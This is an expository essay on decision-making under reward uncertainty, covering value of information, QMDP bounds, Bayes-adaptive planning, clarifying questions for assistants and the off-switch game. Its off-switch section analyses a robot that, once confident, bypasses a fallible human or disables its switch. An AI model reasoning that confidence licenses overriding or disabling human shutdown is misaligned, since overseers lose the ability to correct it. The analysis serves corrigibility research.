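*Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) sets out the two quantities together for a planner who wants a high payoff. Let $v(x,\xi)$ be the best payoff after first decision $x$ if the random quantities turn out to be $\xi$, and let $x^{EV}$ be the decision that is best when $\xi$ equals its average. Then

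$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\max_x v(x,\xi)\big] - \max_x \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[v(x,\xi)\big],$$

$$\text{VSS} = \max_x \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[v(x,\xi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[v(x^{EV},\xi)\big].$$

Neither the EVPI nor the VSS can be negative. The EVPI is what the planner would gain from better information, and the VSS is what it gains by planning better with the information it has.

In Madansky's factory the VSS is zero, since a planner who assumes an average demand of 95 ships 95 items, which is the best shipment. The two match only because the market price is twice the shipping cost, which makes the best shipment the median demand, and because the median of a uniform distribution equals its mean. If the market price were \$1.25, the best shipment would be 80 items, at an average cost of \$100. Shipping 95 would cost \$102.81 on average, for a VSS of \$2.81.

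Madansky also proved that planning on the average is exact if the cost is linear in the random quantity, apart from any part that the decision doesn't affect. The factory, which he presents as an example, doesn't meet this condition because its cost has a kink where demand overtakes the shipment. His paper of the following year, *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems*, gives further conditions and bounds on the error.

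If an agent is unsure of the reward and will learn nothing more about it, the value of each policy is linear in the reward. The agent therefore loses no expected reward by planning with the mean reward function, and the value of the stochastic solution (VSS) is zero. This is the mean-reward theorem in the terms of operations research. The linearity fails if a signpost will show the agent which turn is better, because the value of walking is then the value of the better turn.

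| The fork | No signpost | Signpost at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the optimal values | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best the agent can expect | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Mean-reward rule | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| EVPI | 0.3 | 0 |
| VSS | 0 | 0.3 |

Without the signpost, the agent plans perfectly well but lacks information, whereas with the signpost it will have all the information it needs, so only a bad plan can stop it from doing well.

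Real planning problems often look more like the right-hand column. *A Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization Framework for Environmentally Sensitive Oil Spill Response* (2025) allocates clean-up resources in the Arctic across five scenarios. Its stochastic plan scores 1.99, the same as with perfect information, while the plan based on averages scores 1.47. *Securing the Flow* (2026) plans energy stockpiles and shipping routes around blocked straits. Its VSS is about 1.35% of the total cost, and its EVPI is only 0.03%.

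The value of the stochastic solution (VSS) and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) can also move in opposite directions. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) models the choice of which health facilities to protect against floods. As the budget grows from \$50 million to \$600 million, the VSS rises from \$210 million to \$755 million, while the EVPI falls from \$121 million to \$10 million. Planning on the average flood depth leads to serious underinvestment, which costs more as the budget grows.

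None of this counts against averaging rewards. The flood planners average the depth of water, and damage need not be proportional to depth.

### QMDP and the chain of bounds

*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced QMDP, which is the averaged-value rule with hidden states instead of reward hypotheses. By the calculation in the signpost example, QMDP's score is correct if all uncertainty about the state ends after one step.

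The assumption saves a lot of computation. An exact solution represents the agent's expected reward with a set of linear functions of its beliefs, one for each plan. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* uses a test maze with 20 rooms, six actions and eight possible observations. Planning one step ahead takes at most six of these functions, but planning two steps ahead can produce $6 \times 6^8$, or about ten million, before the solver discards the redundant ones. QMDP needs at most six, however far ahead it plans. Hauskrecht tried three exact algorithms on this small maze, and all three failed.

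He also placed QMDP in a chain of approximations. For the same beliefs,

$$\text{no observations} \;\le\; \text{exact} \;\le\; \text{fast informed bound} \;\le\; \text{QMDP} \;\le\; \text{plain average}.$$

The links differ only in how much the agent knows when it chooses how to continue. In the exact calculation, it picks a continuation for each observation it might receive. In the fast informed bound, which Hauskrecht introduced, it picks one for each combination of an observation and the hidden state it has just left. In QMDP, it picks one for each hidden state it might arrive in. In the plain average, it also knows the current state before its first action. Algebraically, each step to the right moves a maximum inside a sum, which cannot lower the result.

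In the maze, the fast informed bound was tighter than QMDP and led to better control on average, although Hauskrecht had no proof that it always would. When only the reward function is uncertain and the agent can see its physical state, the two methods give the same value. The only hidden part of the state is then the true reward hypothesis, which never changes, so revealing the previous hidden state also reveals the current one.

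At the lower end, an agent that ignores all evidence about the reward can still earn the optimal value for the mean reward. The value of the Bayes-optimal policy therefore lies between two numbers that ordinary MDP solvers can compute:

$$V^*_{\bar R}(s) \;\le\; V_{\text{Bayes}}(s) \;\le\; \max_a \sum_i P(R_i \mid D)\, Q^*_{R_i}(s,a).$$

If the two bounds are close, the hard calculation of the true value between them adds little. In the fork example, the bounds are 0.6 and 0.9. Neither can be tightened without knowing whether there is a signpost, because the true value is 0.6 without one and 0.9 with one.

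QMDP does gather information in some problems, as Hauskrecht points out, although people often say it never does. Suppose the agent at the junction could spend a step asking which turn leads to the reward. Asking and then turning the right way is worth 0.9 under either hypothesis, while each turn is worth 0.5 on average, so an agent following the averaged-value rule asks. But the rule would also assign 0.9 to spending the step doing nothing, because it values both options as if the agent will know the answer afterwards.

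Hauskrecht also tested a compromise in which the agent works out how its beliefs would change after each possible next observation and applies the approximation only from there. The agent still assumes that it will learn the truth, but one step later. The compromise usually improved control in the maze but made each decision slower.

### Keeping the whole distribution

An average of $Q^*$ values summarises a probability distribution over $Q^*$, and an agent that has the distribution can also use it in other ways. In *Bayesian Q-learning*, Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998) considered an agent that initially knows neither the rewards nor the dynamics. For each state and action, the agent keeps a probability distribution over $Q^*$ instead of the single running estimate used in ordinary Q-learning. Dearden and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an action from these distributions.

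Greedy selection, which is the averaged-value rule, takes the action with the highest mean value. Dearden and colleagues note that it does not try to explore, because it ignores how uncertain each mean is. Q-value sampling draws one value from each action's distribution and takes the action with the highest draw, so the probability of selecting an action equals the probability that it is the best one.

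Their third method adds a bonus to each mean for what the agent might learn. This bonus is called the myopic value of perfect information, and it is the expected gain from discovering the true value of that action alone. The discovery has value only if it changes the agent's choice, either because an action that looked inferior turns out to be the best or because the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the runner-up.

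For example, suppose action A is worth 0.6 for certain and action B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. B has a mean of 0.5. Half the time, learning B's value would let the agent gain 0.4 by switching from A, so B's bonus is 0.2. This brings B's total to 0.7, which is more than A's 0.6, so the agent tries B. If B were worth 2 or −1 instead, its mean would be the same but its bonus would be 0.7. Q-value sampling would choose B equally often in both cases, because B is the better action with probability one half in each.

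In the largest of the three test problems, the agent collected flags in a maze with 264 states. Over the second 20,000 steps, the bonus method earned 1,099.5 on average, while Q-value sampling, updating its distributions in the same way, earned 121.9. The best of the older methods, which chooses randomly but favours actions with high estimates, earned 1,024.3. In the smallest problem, an older method stayed slightly ahead. The experiments show that two agents with the same kind of distribution can perform very differently depending on how they use it, but they don't measure how much the plain average would have lost, because there are no results for greedy selection.

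The distributions themselves were less satisfactory. An agent observes rewards one at a time but never a $Q^*$ value, so it has to rely on its own estimates of later rewards. Dearden and colleagues found that a simple way of doing this made the agent overconfident, and that a more careful way required numerical integration. They also treated the agent's beliefs about different actions as independent, although they knew that the Bellman equations link them by defining each $Q^*$ value in terms of the ones that follow it.

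*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) and *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) start from those equations and study tasks that end at a goal and have no discounting. In these tasks, each observed reward must equal the $Q^*$ value of the action taken minus the expected $Q^*$ value of the best action afterwards. So an agent that gets zero reward for walking to a fork learns that walking is worth exactly as much as the better turn, even if it has no idea which turn that is.

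When rewards contain no noise, each new state-action pair reduces the dimension of the set of possible $Q^*$ functions by one. Such a thin set is hard to sample from, so both papers widen it by adding a little artificial noise. Ho and colleagues show that the posterior can then give substantial probability to policies that never reach the goal. They also criticise many earlier Bayesian methods for treating a single estimate of $Q^*$ as data, which makes the resulting uncertainty hard to interpret. On Deep Sea, a standard test of exploration, their method needed less data than methods of that kind.

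Both papers use the posterior to find the probability that each policy is optimal. To act, the agent draws one complete $Q^*$ function and follows the best policy for it, a method called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling. Unlike the average, a single draw describes one possible world, so the agent can carry out the corresponding plan.

But the probability of being optimal is a poor guide to a choice the agent faces only once. In the original fork, taking the sure 0.6 is optimal under neither hypothesis, so its probability of being optimal is zero. Posterior sampling therefore always walks and earns 0.45 on average, as the averaged-value rule does. Posterior sampling makes sense if the agent will face the same fork many times and sees what it earns, because after one attempt it knows which turn gives the reward and can earn 0.9 every time.

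An agent with a posterior over $Q^*$ can still follow the mean-reward rule. If it knows the dynamics, it can recover the mean reward by rearranging the definition of $Q^*$ and averaging:

$$\bar R(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q^*(s,a)\big] - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

For walking in the fork, this gives $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$, which is correct. The agent has to take the maximum under each hypothesis before averaging. If it stored only the average $Q^*$ of each turn, it would use 0.5 instead of 1 and conclude that walking itself has a reward of 0.45.

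## The case for planning around what will be learned

The mean-reward rule assumes that the agent will learn nothing more about the reward function, and the averaged-value rule assumes that it will learn everything after its first action. Most agents are somewhere in between, becoming somewhat more certain when they receive a smaller reward than they expected or an answer from the person they work for. On the third view, an agent should work out what it might observe after each action, how its posterior would change, and what it would do next.

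In *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) find both mistakes in existing reinforcement learning methods. One group of methods, which they call myopic, applies the current posterior to every future step, and the other makes the same assumption as QMDP. Neither group finds the Bayes-optimal policy in general.

### A recursion over beliefs

The true reward hypothesis is again a hidden part of the state, but the agent knows its own posterior $b$, so it can plan over pairs $(s,b)$ of a physical state and a posterior. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) traces this idea to work on "dual control" in the 1960s. Its modern form is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, an ordinary MDP whose states are these pairs.

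Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, lands in $s'$ and observes $o$, which has probability $O(o \mid s,a,s',R_i)$ under hypothesis $R_i$. Bayes' theorem gives the new posterior, $b'_i \propto b_i\, O(o \mid s,a,s',R_i)$. The highest expected value the agent can reach then satisfies

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ \bar R_b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_o P(o \mid b,s,a,s')\, V(s',b') \Big],$$

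where $\bar R_b$ is the posterior-mean reward under $b$, and $P(o \mid b,s,a,s')$ is the average over hypotheses of the probability of observing $o$.

The mean reward is still the right measure of each immediate reward, and the three views differ only in the last term. Replacing the new posterior $b'$ with the old one gives the mean-reward rule, while replacing $V(s',b')$ with the average of the optimal values under $b'$ gives the averaged-value rule.

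Written out over several steps, the recursion has the form

$$\max_{a_0}\ \mathbb{E}_{o_1}\ \max_{a_1}\ \mathbb{E}_{o_2}\ \max_{a_2} \cdots$$

In the formula for the value of the best plan, maximisations over actions and averages over observations alternate in the order in which the agent acts and observes. An action can depend on an observation only if the average over that observation is to the left of the maximisation over that action. Whether to maximise or average first therefore has to be decided separately for each choice, based on what the agent will know at that point.

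### Between the two quantities

Two facts about the recursion explain why the value of the Bayes-optimal policy lies between the best expected value without learning and the average of the optimal values. First, $V(s,b)$ is convex in $b$, like the best expected value without learning, but its maximum is over plans for responding to observations. Second, the agent's possible future posteriors average out to its current one, so an agent that is 50% sure of a hypothesis can't expect to become 70% sure of it.

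Together these facts give

$$V(s',b) \;\le\; \sum_o P(o)\, V(s',b') \;\le\; \sum_i b_i V^*_{R_i}(s').$$

The left-hand inequality is Jensen's. The right-hand one holds because a convex function never rises above the flat surface joining its values at the points of certainty. Applying both at every step gives the full ordering:

$$V^*_{\bar R}(s) \;\le\; V(s,b) \;\le\; \max_a \sum_i b_i Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_i b_i V^*_{R_i}(s).$$

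For a single choice, one formula covers the whole range. Wang (2026), in *Revelation Control*, writes the value of choosing with information $I$ as

$$V_B(I) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q_a \mid I]\big],$$

where $Q_a$ is the uncertain payoff of action $a$. With no information this is the maximum of the averages, and with complete information it is the average of the maxima. More information never lowers the value. It leaves the value unchanged exactly when the agent could have picked a best action without it.

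This guarantee applies to a hypothesis that stays fixed. In *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, Shaiderman and Solan (2026) study someone who must predict a changing state on a set date and gets one yes-or-no observation in each earlier period. They prove that observing for longer can lower the chance of success, because the state also has longer to change. Suppose a submarine is in one of two places today, with probabilities two thirds and one third, and moves to one of the two at random each night. The best guess of its position today is right two thirds of the time, but a guess of its position on any later day is right only half the time, even after daily observation. A person whose preferences drift could pose the same problem for an agent trying to learn them.

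### The fork with an unreliable signpost

Suppose that the agent can read the signpost at the junction without penalty, but the signpost points to the better turn only with probability $q$, which is at least one half. The two hypotheses are equally likely, so when the signpost points left, the agent's probability for hypothesis 1 rises from one half to $q$. Turning left is then worth $q$ and turning right $1-q$. If the signpost points right, these values are swapped. The junction is therefore worth $q$ whichever way the signpost points, and walking there is worth $0.9q$. This exceeds the sure 0.6 when $q$ is greater than two thirds.

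| Accuracy of the signpost | Walking, by the mean-reward rule | Walking, by the recursion | Walking, by the averaged-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Neither simple rule's choice depends on the signpost's accuracy. The mean-reward rule always takes the 0.6, which is right for the first two rows, and the averaged-value rule always walks, which is right for the other three.

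A signpost can also be informative but worthless. Suppose the agent starts out 80% sure of hypothesis 1 and the signpost is 70% accurate. If the signpost points right, the agent's probability for hypothesis 1 falls to about 63%, but left is still the better turn. The agent turns left whatever it reads, so walking is worth 0.72 with or without the signpost. The signpost would add value only if it were more than 80% accurate.

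### Why replanning is not enough

Replanning with the new posterior mean after every observation doesn't fix the mean-reward rule. The agent still values each action as if its posterior will stay the same, so it gives the action no credit for what it might reveal and, in the fork example, never reaches the signpost.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) works through a longer example. A caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving between the weed and a nearby bush subtracts 5 from the reward. With probability 0.1, eating at the bush gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. The caterpillar finds out which by eating there. The discount factor is 0.95.

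Eating at the weed forever is worth $21/0.05 = 420$. The bush gives an average reward of 15 per step, so moving there for good is worth 280. The replanning caterpillar stays on the weed, and because it never learns about the bush, it makes the same choice at every step. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar tries the bush once and returns if there is nothing to eat, for an expected value of 600.

Even if we put the replanning caterpillar on the bush, it leaves without taking a bite. It values going straight back to the weed at 394, and one bite followed by the trip back at 389 (the paper prints 369, but its formula gives 389). The bite is really worth 637, because the caterpillar would replan and stay if it found food, but it doesn't take this later replanning into account when it values the bite.

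The averaged-value rule does no better here. It scores going to the bush at 617 and eating at the weed for one more step at 650, because it calculates as if the agent will know about the bush by the next step wherever it is. The agent therefore stays and eats. At the next step it has learned nothing new, so the calculation gives the same result and it stays again. Both rules therefore earn 420. The four quantities in the ordering above are 420, 600, 650 and 662.5.

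The average of the optimal values exceeds the mean-reward value by 242.5. Planning to learn recovers 180 of this. The remaining 62.5 is unavoidably lost because learning the reward function requires a trip that is wasted nine times in ten.

The Bayes-optimal policy does not always explore. If the discount factor is below about 0.815, the caterpillar should stay on the weed, because food at the bush would come too late to justify the trip. In an earlier version of the paper, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) conclude more generally that a learning algorithm may be exploring too much if it always ends up with the optimal policy for the true problem, as theorists often require.

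### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a situation into two parts. Let $h$ be everything the agent has observed so far and $h_0$ its starting point, before it has observed anything. Then

$$V(s,h) = \underbrace{V(s,h) - V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

The value of opportunity is the value of being in the physical state $s$ with the original beliefs. The value of information is how much the agent's observations have changed the value of being in that state. Standing near a known source of reward has a high value of opportunity. Watching random images on a television has no value of information, however surprising the images are, because they don't help the agent earn reward.

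This is an identity. The value of opportunity differs from the value under the mean reward because it already includes what the agent could still learn. At the bush it is 637, which assumes that the caterpillar will take a bite and respond to the result. The value of information can be negative for a particular outcome. After one bite the caterpillar's prospects are worth 3,000 if there is food and 394 if there isn't. Subtracting 637 gives an information value of 2,363 if there is food and −243 if there isn't. The average is about 18, which is small because the caterpillar was about to get the same information from one bite anyway.

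The split helps engineers diagnose problems with the extra rewards they add to encourage exploration. A bonus for visiting new states stands in for the value of information, and a bonus for getting closer to a goal stands in for the value of opportunity. A bonus that matches neither misdirects the agent, as when a reward for seeing unpredictable images keeps it watching the television.

Lidayan and colleagues also prove which bonuses leave the Bayes-optimal learning strategy unchanged in every problem. Let $\phi(h)$ be any numerical score for the agent's history $h$. A bonus of $\gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$ at each step never changes the optimal strategy, because the terms cancel over time and leave a constant. Any bonus of another form changes it in some problem.

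An experiment tested this by training a neural network to play two slot machines, which pay out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The network has ten pulls and doesn't know which machine is which. The score was the number of pulls so far on the first machine to pay out. With a bonus of the safe form based on this score, the network learned faster than with no bonus and still converged to the optimal strategy. With the score itself as the bonus, the network kept pulling whichever machine had paid out first, even when it was the worse one, and never reached optimal play.

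### What a question is worth

An agent that works for a person can often ask about the reward function. If the answer arrives at once, the net value of a question is

$$\sum_o P(o)\, V^*_{\bar R \mid o}(s) \;-\; V^*_{\bar R}(s) \;-\; \text{cost},$$

where $\bar R \mid o$ is the posterior-mean reward after answer $o$. The agent plans once for each possible answer, averages the results, and subtracts what it could earn without asking. If it will learn nothing after the answer, the mean-reward rule is exactly right within each term. The calculation therefore needs only one ordinary MDP for each possible answer, plus one for no answer.

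Cohn and colleagues study a robot whose busy operator may take several steps to reply. The robot must choose both a question and a policy to follow while it waits, because the value of the answer depends on where the robot is when it arrives. Suppose the agent at the fork asks which turn is better and will receive a correct answer one step later. If it walks to the junction while it waits, it gets there just in time to use the answer and earns 0.9. If it stands still, it earns 0.81. If it follows the mean-reward policy, it earns 0.6 and cannot use the answer.

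To keep the calculation manageable, Cohn and colleagues' robot assumes that each question will be its last, and replans after every answer. It can therefore badly undervalue questions that are useful only together. Suppose there are two clues, each equally likely to be red or blue, and left is the better turn if and only if their colours match. Learning one colour leaves the odds that left is better at 50–50, so a robot that considers one question at a time values each at zero, even though learning both colours is worth 0.3 at the fork.

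*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to assistants built on language models. Using a method called REVOIR, the assistant keeps a short, weighted list of plain-language guesses about what the user wants. It proposes several questions, simulates the user's answer to each under the different guesses, updates the weights, and estimates how good its best response would then be. It asks a question only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading and answering, is better than that of acting immediately.

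In many earlier methods, the assistant asks whichever question would most reduce its uncertainty. This can lead it to ask questions whose answers would not change its response, just as the 70% accurate signpost would not change the decision of an agent that is already 80% sure.

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One language model played the user, and another graded the final answers from 0 to 1. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the grades in 41 of 57. When an assistant could give only one final answer, methods based on reducing uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With ordinary prompting, the model asked very few questions and gave worse answers. Giving it more time to reason, beyond a low setting, made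 it ask even fewer.

In a second version, the user could correct a wrong answer. Acting then also produces information, which can make asking first less valuable. Suppose the agent at the fork could take one path, find out whether it was wrong, and if so go back and try the other path two steps later. Guessing would then be worth $(0.9 + 0.729)/2 \approx 0.81$, and a perfect answer beforehand would add only about 0.09, compared with 0.3 when there is no second chance. With the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, only REVOIR's total number of questions and corrections fell when corrections became possible.

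In the second test, ADAPT, the assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated house with over 230 objects while respecting preferences the user had not mentioned, such as using non-dairy milk. The table shows the share of preferences each method satisfied. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR with and without examples of other users in its prompt.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| REVOIR with examples, users among the examples | 58.8% |
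| REVOIR with examples, new users | 56.0% |
| REVOIR without examples, familiar set of users | 51.5% |
| REVOIR without examples, new users | 49.5% |
| A model trained to ask clarifying questions | 44% |

REVOIR asked roughly a fifth as many questions as the trained model. Without examples, it performed about as well as an assistant that always asks, while asking one eleventh as many questions. With examples, it scored about six points higher than that assistant.

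REVOIR must also have made better use of the answers, because better decisions about when to ask can't explain that last margin. An ideal agent never does worse by getting answers without a penalty, and the penalty per question here was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. The researchers report that the way REVOIR updated its guesses helped substantially. Like Cohn and colleagues' robot, it looks only one question ahead, and nobody has yet tested it with real users.

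### The off-switch game

A person who can stop a robot is also a source of information about the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed this situation in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's utility to a human, $u$. It can take the action at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or wait and let the human decide. A rational human who knows $u$ lets the robot act if $u$ is positive and switches it off if $u$ is negative.

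Acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[u]$ and waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]$. The incentive to wait is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0),$$

which is the average of the maximum minus the maximum of the average, for a choice between two actions. If $u$ is equally likely to be 5 or −3, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 2.5, so the incentive is 1.5.

Wang's formula for two-action choices helps explain where this incentive comes from. Let $A$ be the expected gain from the cases where $u$ is positive, counting the others as zero, and let $B$ be the expected loss from the cases where it is negative. Then $\Delta$ is the smaller of $A$ and $B$. Here $A$ is 2.5 and $B$ is 1.5. Because $A$ is larger, the robot would act if it decided alone, so the human's decision helps only by preventing the loss.

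Humans also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the value of $u$, the incentive to wait becomes

$$\min(A,B) - \varepsilon(A+B).$$

In the example, the robot should wait as long as the human is wrong less than 37.5% of the time. But if the robot is certain about $u$, either $A$ or $B$ is zero, and any chance of error makes waiting worse than deciding alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result for a more detailed model of the human. If the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot asks so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

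The main objection is that the incentive disappears once there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the robot studies the human until it is 99% sure that $u$ is 5 rather than −3. Its incentive to wait for a perfect human falls from 1.5 to 0.03, and it will bypass a human who is wrong more than about 0.6% of the time. The original game leaves this out because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

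If the robot's posterior is correct, ignoring the human at that point is the better choice by the human's own standards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues, which found that an agent with a good model of an imperfectly rational human can serve them better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following literal instructions. But if the true reward function is missing from the robot's hypotheses, evidence can still make it certain of a wrong one. The formula then gives the robot no reason to wait, even though the human's objection may be the only remaining sign of the mistake.

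The argument supports deference from an agent that is uncertain and has roughly the right hypotheses, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will remain correctable once either condition fails. *The Veto Variable* likewise requires the agent's uncertainty to be calibrated for the result to hold. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead specifies a small set of utilities that guarantee correctability in a version of the game where the human and the agent may observe different things.

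### The cost of an exact solution

The recursion is easy to write down but often impossible to solve. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count the pairs of states and posteriors that an agent with unknown dynamics might reach. If every state can lead to every other, there are $|S|^t$ such pairs after $t$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With five states and ten steps, there are almost 10 million pairs.

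Uncertainty about the reward alone can be much easier to handle. With two hypotheses and repeated readings of the same signpost, the posterior depends only on how many readings pointed each way, so ten readings can lead to only 11 posteriors. Planning becomes harder when many rewards are unknown independently. If 20 places each hold a reward that is either high or low, each place can be unexplored, known to be high or known to be low, which gives $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible states of knowledge.

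Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computation. The agent can search only a few steps ahead and use a rough estimate for later steps, or it can sample only a few of the possible observations at each step. It can also add a bonus for the value of learning about each action, as Dearden and colleagues did. But they calculated that bonus by looking only one step ahead, so it can miss the value of information that becomes useful later.

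Fellows and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the recursion. Their networks take the agent's whole history as input, so the estimated value of an action can account for what the agent will learn from it. They tested the method on a simulated rescue mission, in which an agent had to find four victims on a seven-by-seven grid while avoiding eight hazards. The method solved the task and came close to Bayes-optimal behaviour with only a few training updates per observation. Two leading methods that assume the uncertainty will soon disappear failed, even in idealised form.

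However, their theoretical explanation of those failures is too broad. Their theorem implies that a method of this kind can only mix policies that are each optimal under some hypothesis. This is true of posterior sampling, which the methods use in practice, but not of the averaged-value rule. In the one-step choice between a sure 0.6 and two gambles, the averaged-value rule selects the 0.6, which is optimal under neither hypothesis.

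## When the first two rules choose different actions, and what the error costs

Suppose now that the agent will learn nothing more about the reward, either from a signpost or by asking questions. It knows the dynamics and the discount factor, which are the same under every hypothesis. The mean-reward rule then achieves the highest expected value. If the averaged-value rule leads to a policy with a lower value under the mean reward, that is an error, and we can calculate how much expected value the agent loses.

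The error requires at least two decisions, because it comes from crediting the first action with a different continuation under each hypothesis.

### The extra term in the Bellman equation

Let $b_i$ be the posterior probability of hypothesis $R_i$, and let $\tilde Q(s,a) = \sum_i b_i Q^*_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the averaged optimal action value. Substituting the definition of $Q^*$ gives

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \bar R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_i b_i \max_{a'} Q^*_{R_i}(s',a').$$

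In the Bellman equation for the mean reward, the last part would be the maximum of a single function, $\max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a')$. Here it is an average of several maxima. The difference between the two is the gap at $s'$:

$$g(s') = \sum_i b_i \max_{a'} Q^*_{R_i}(s',a') - \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a').$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when some action in $s'$ is optimal under every hypothesis with positive probability. With this definition, the equation becomes

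$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \Big[\bar R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s')\Big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a').$$

This is the Bellman equation for the reward function in square brackets. With a discount factor below 1 it has only one solution, so $\tilde Q$ is the optimal action value for that reward function. An agent that follows the averaged-value rule therefore behaves as if it earned the mean reward plus a bonus for entering states where the best action depends on which hypothesis is true.

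At the junction in the fork, the average of the maxima is 1 and the maximum of the averages is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. The bonus for walking is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. This raises the value of walking from its true value of 0.45 to 0.9, which leads the agent to walk.

A bonus that is never negative can't lower the optimal value, so $\tilde Q$ is never below the mean-reward $Q^*$. At each step the bonus is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap, and adding up the discounted steps gives

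$$0 \;\le\; \tilde Q(s,a) - Q^*_{\bar R}(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \max_{s'} g(s').$$

This bound is a special case of a result by Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. They study how an agent that has solved several tasks can reuse the solutions for a new task whose reward combines the old tasks' rewards. If the new reward is a weighted average, the algebra is the same as for an uncertain reward, with tasks in place of hypotheses and weights in place of probabilities. Several of the experiments below come from this kind of research.

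In the fork the bound is 4.5, ten times the true excess, because the agent passes through the junction only once. In other cases the bound is exact. Suppose the agent must press one of three buttons at every step forever and never sees what it earns. The first button always gives 0.6. The second gives 1 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, and the third does the reverse. The averaged-value rule scores the first button at 9.6, but pressing it forever is worth only 6, so the excess is 3.6. The gap is 0.4, so the bound is also 3.6.

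Yet the agent presses the correct button, because all three scores are too high by the same 3.6. The other two buttons score 9.5 but are worth 5.9. Overestimates lead to a wrong choice only if a worse action is overestimated by more than the best one.

The bonus also limits the loss from a wrong choice. The averaged-value policy is optimal for the mean reward plus the bonus, so the mean reward it gives up is at most the discounted bonus it collects, which is again at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest gap. In the fork, the agent gives up 0.15 of real value for a bonus of 0.45 that it will never receive. Adamczyk and colleagues bound the loss by adding up the overestimates at all the later states the agent visits instead. In the worst case, their bound is larger by a further factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

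### What the discount factor does

The discount factor multiplies the gap, so it determines how much the error affects the agent's choice. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters and the rules are identical. In the fork, the averaged-value rule scores walking at $\gamma$, so the agent wrongly walks once $\gamma$ is above 0.6. The mean-reward rule scores walking at $\gamma/2$, which is always less than 0.6, so the agent always takes the sure payoff of 0.6. More generally, the averaged-value rule picks the wrong action whenever the sure payoff is between $\gamma/2$ and $\gamma$.

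A more patient agent can lose less. Walking is really worth $\gamma/2$, so the loss is $0.6 - \gamma/2$, which falls from about 0.3 when $\gamma$ is just above 0.6 to 0.15 when it is 0.9 and close to 0.1 when it is nearly 1.

The loss doesn't shrink in this way if the agent can also wait. Suppose it is already at the junction and can turn left, turn right or wait a step. Each turn is worth 0.5 on average, but the averaged-value rule scores waiting at $\gamma$, because under either hypothesis the agent could wait one step and then take the better turn. If $\gamma$ is above 0.5, the agent waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it keeps waiting and never earns a reward. Under the mean-reward rule, it turns at once for an expected reward of 0.5.

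Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this example, call such a state an attractor, and compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't decide between two equally good options. Unlike the donkey, the agent waits because waiting has a strictly higher score than either turn, so tossing a coin to break the tie between the turns would not help. The agent also waits if the two payoffs differ, as long as $\gamma$ is high enough.

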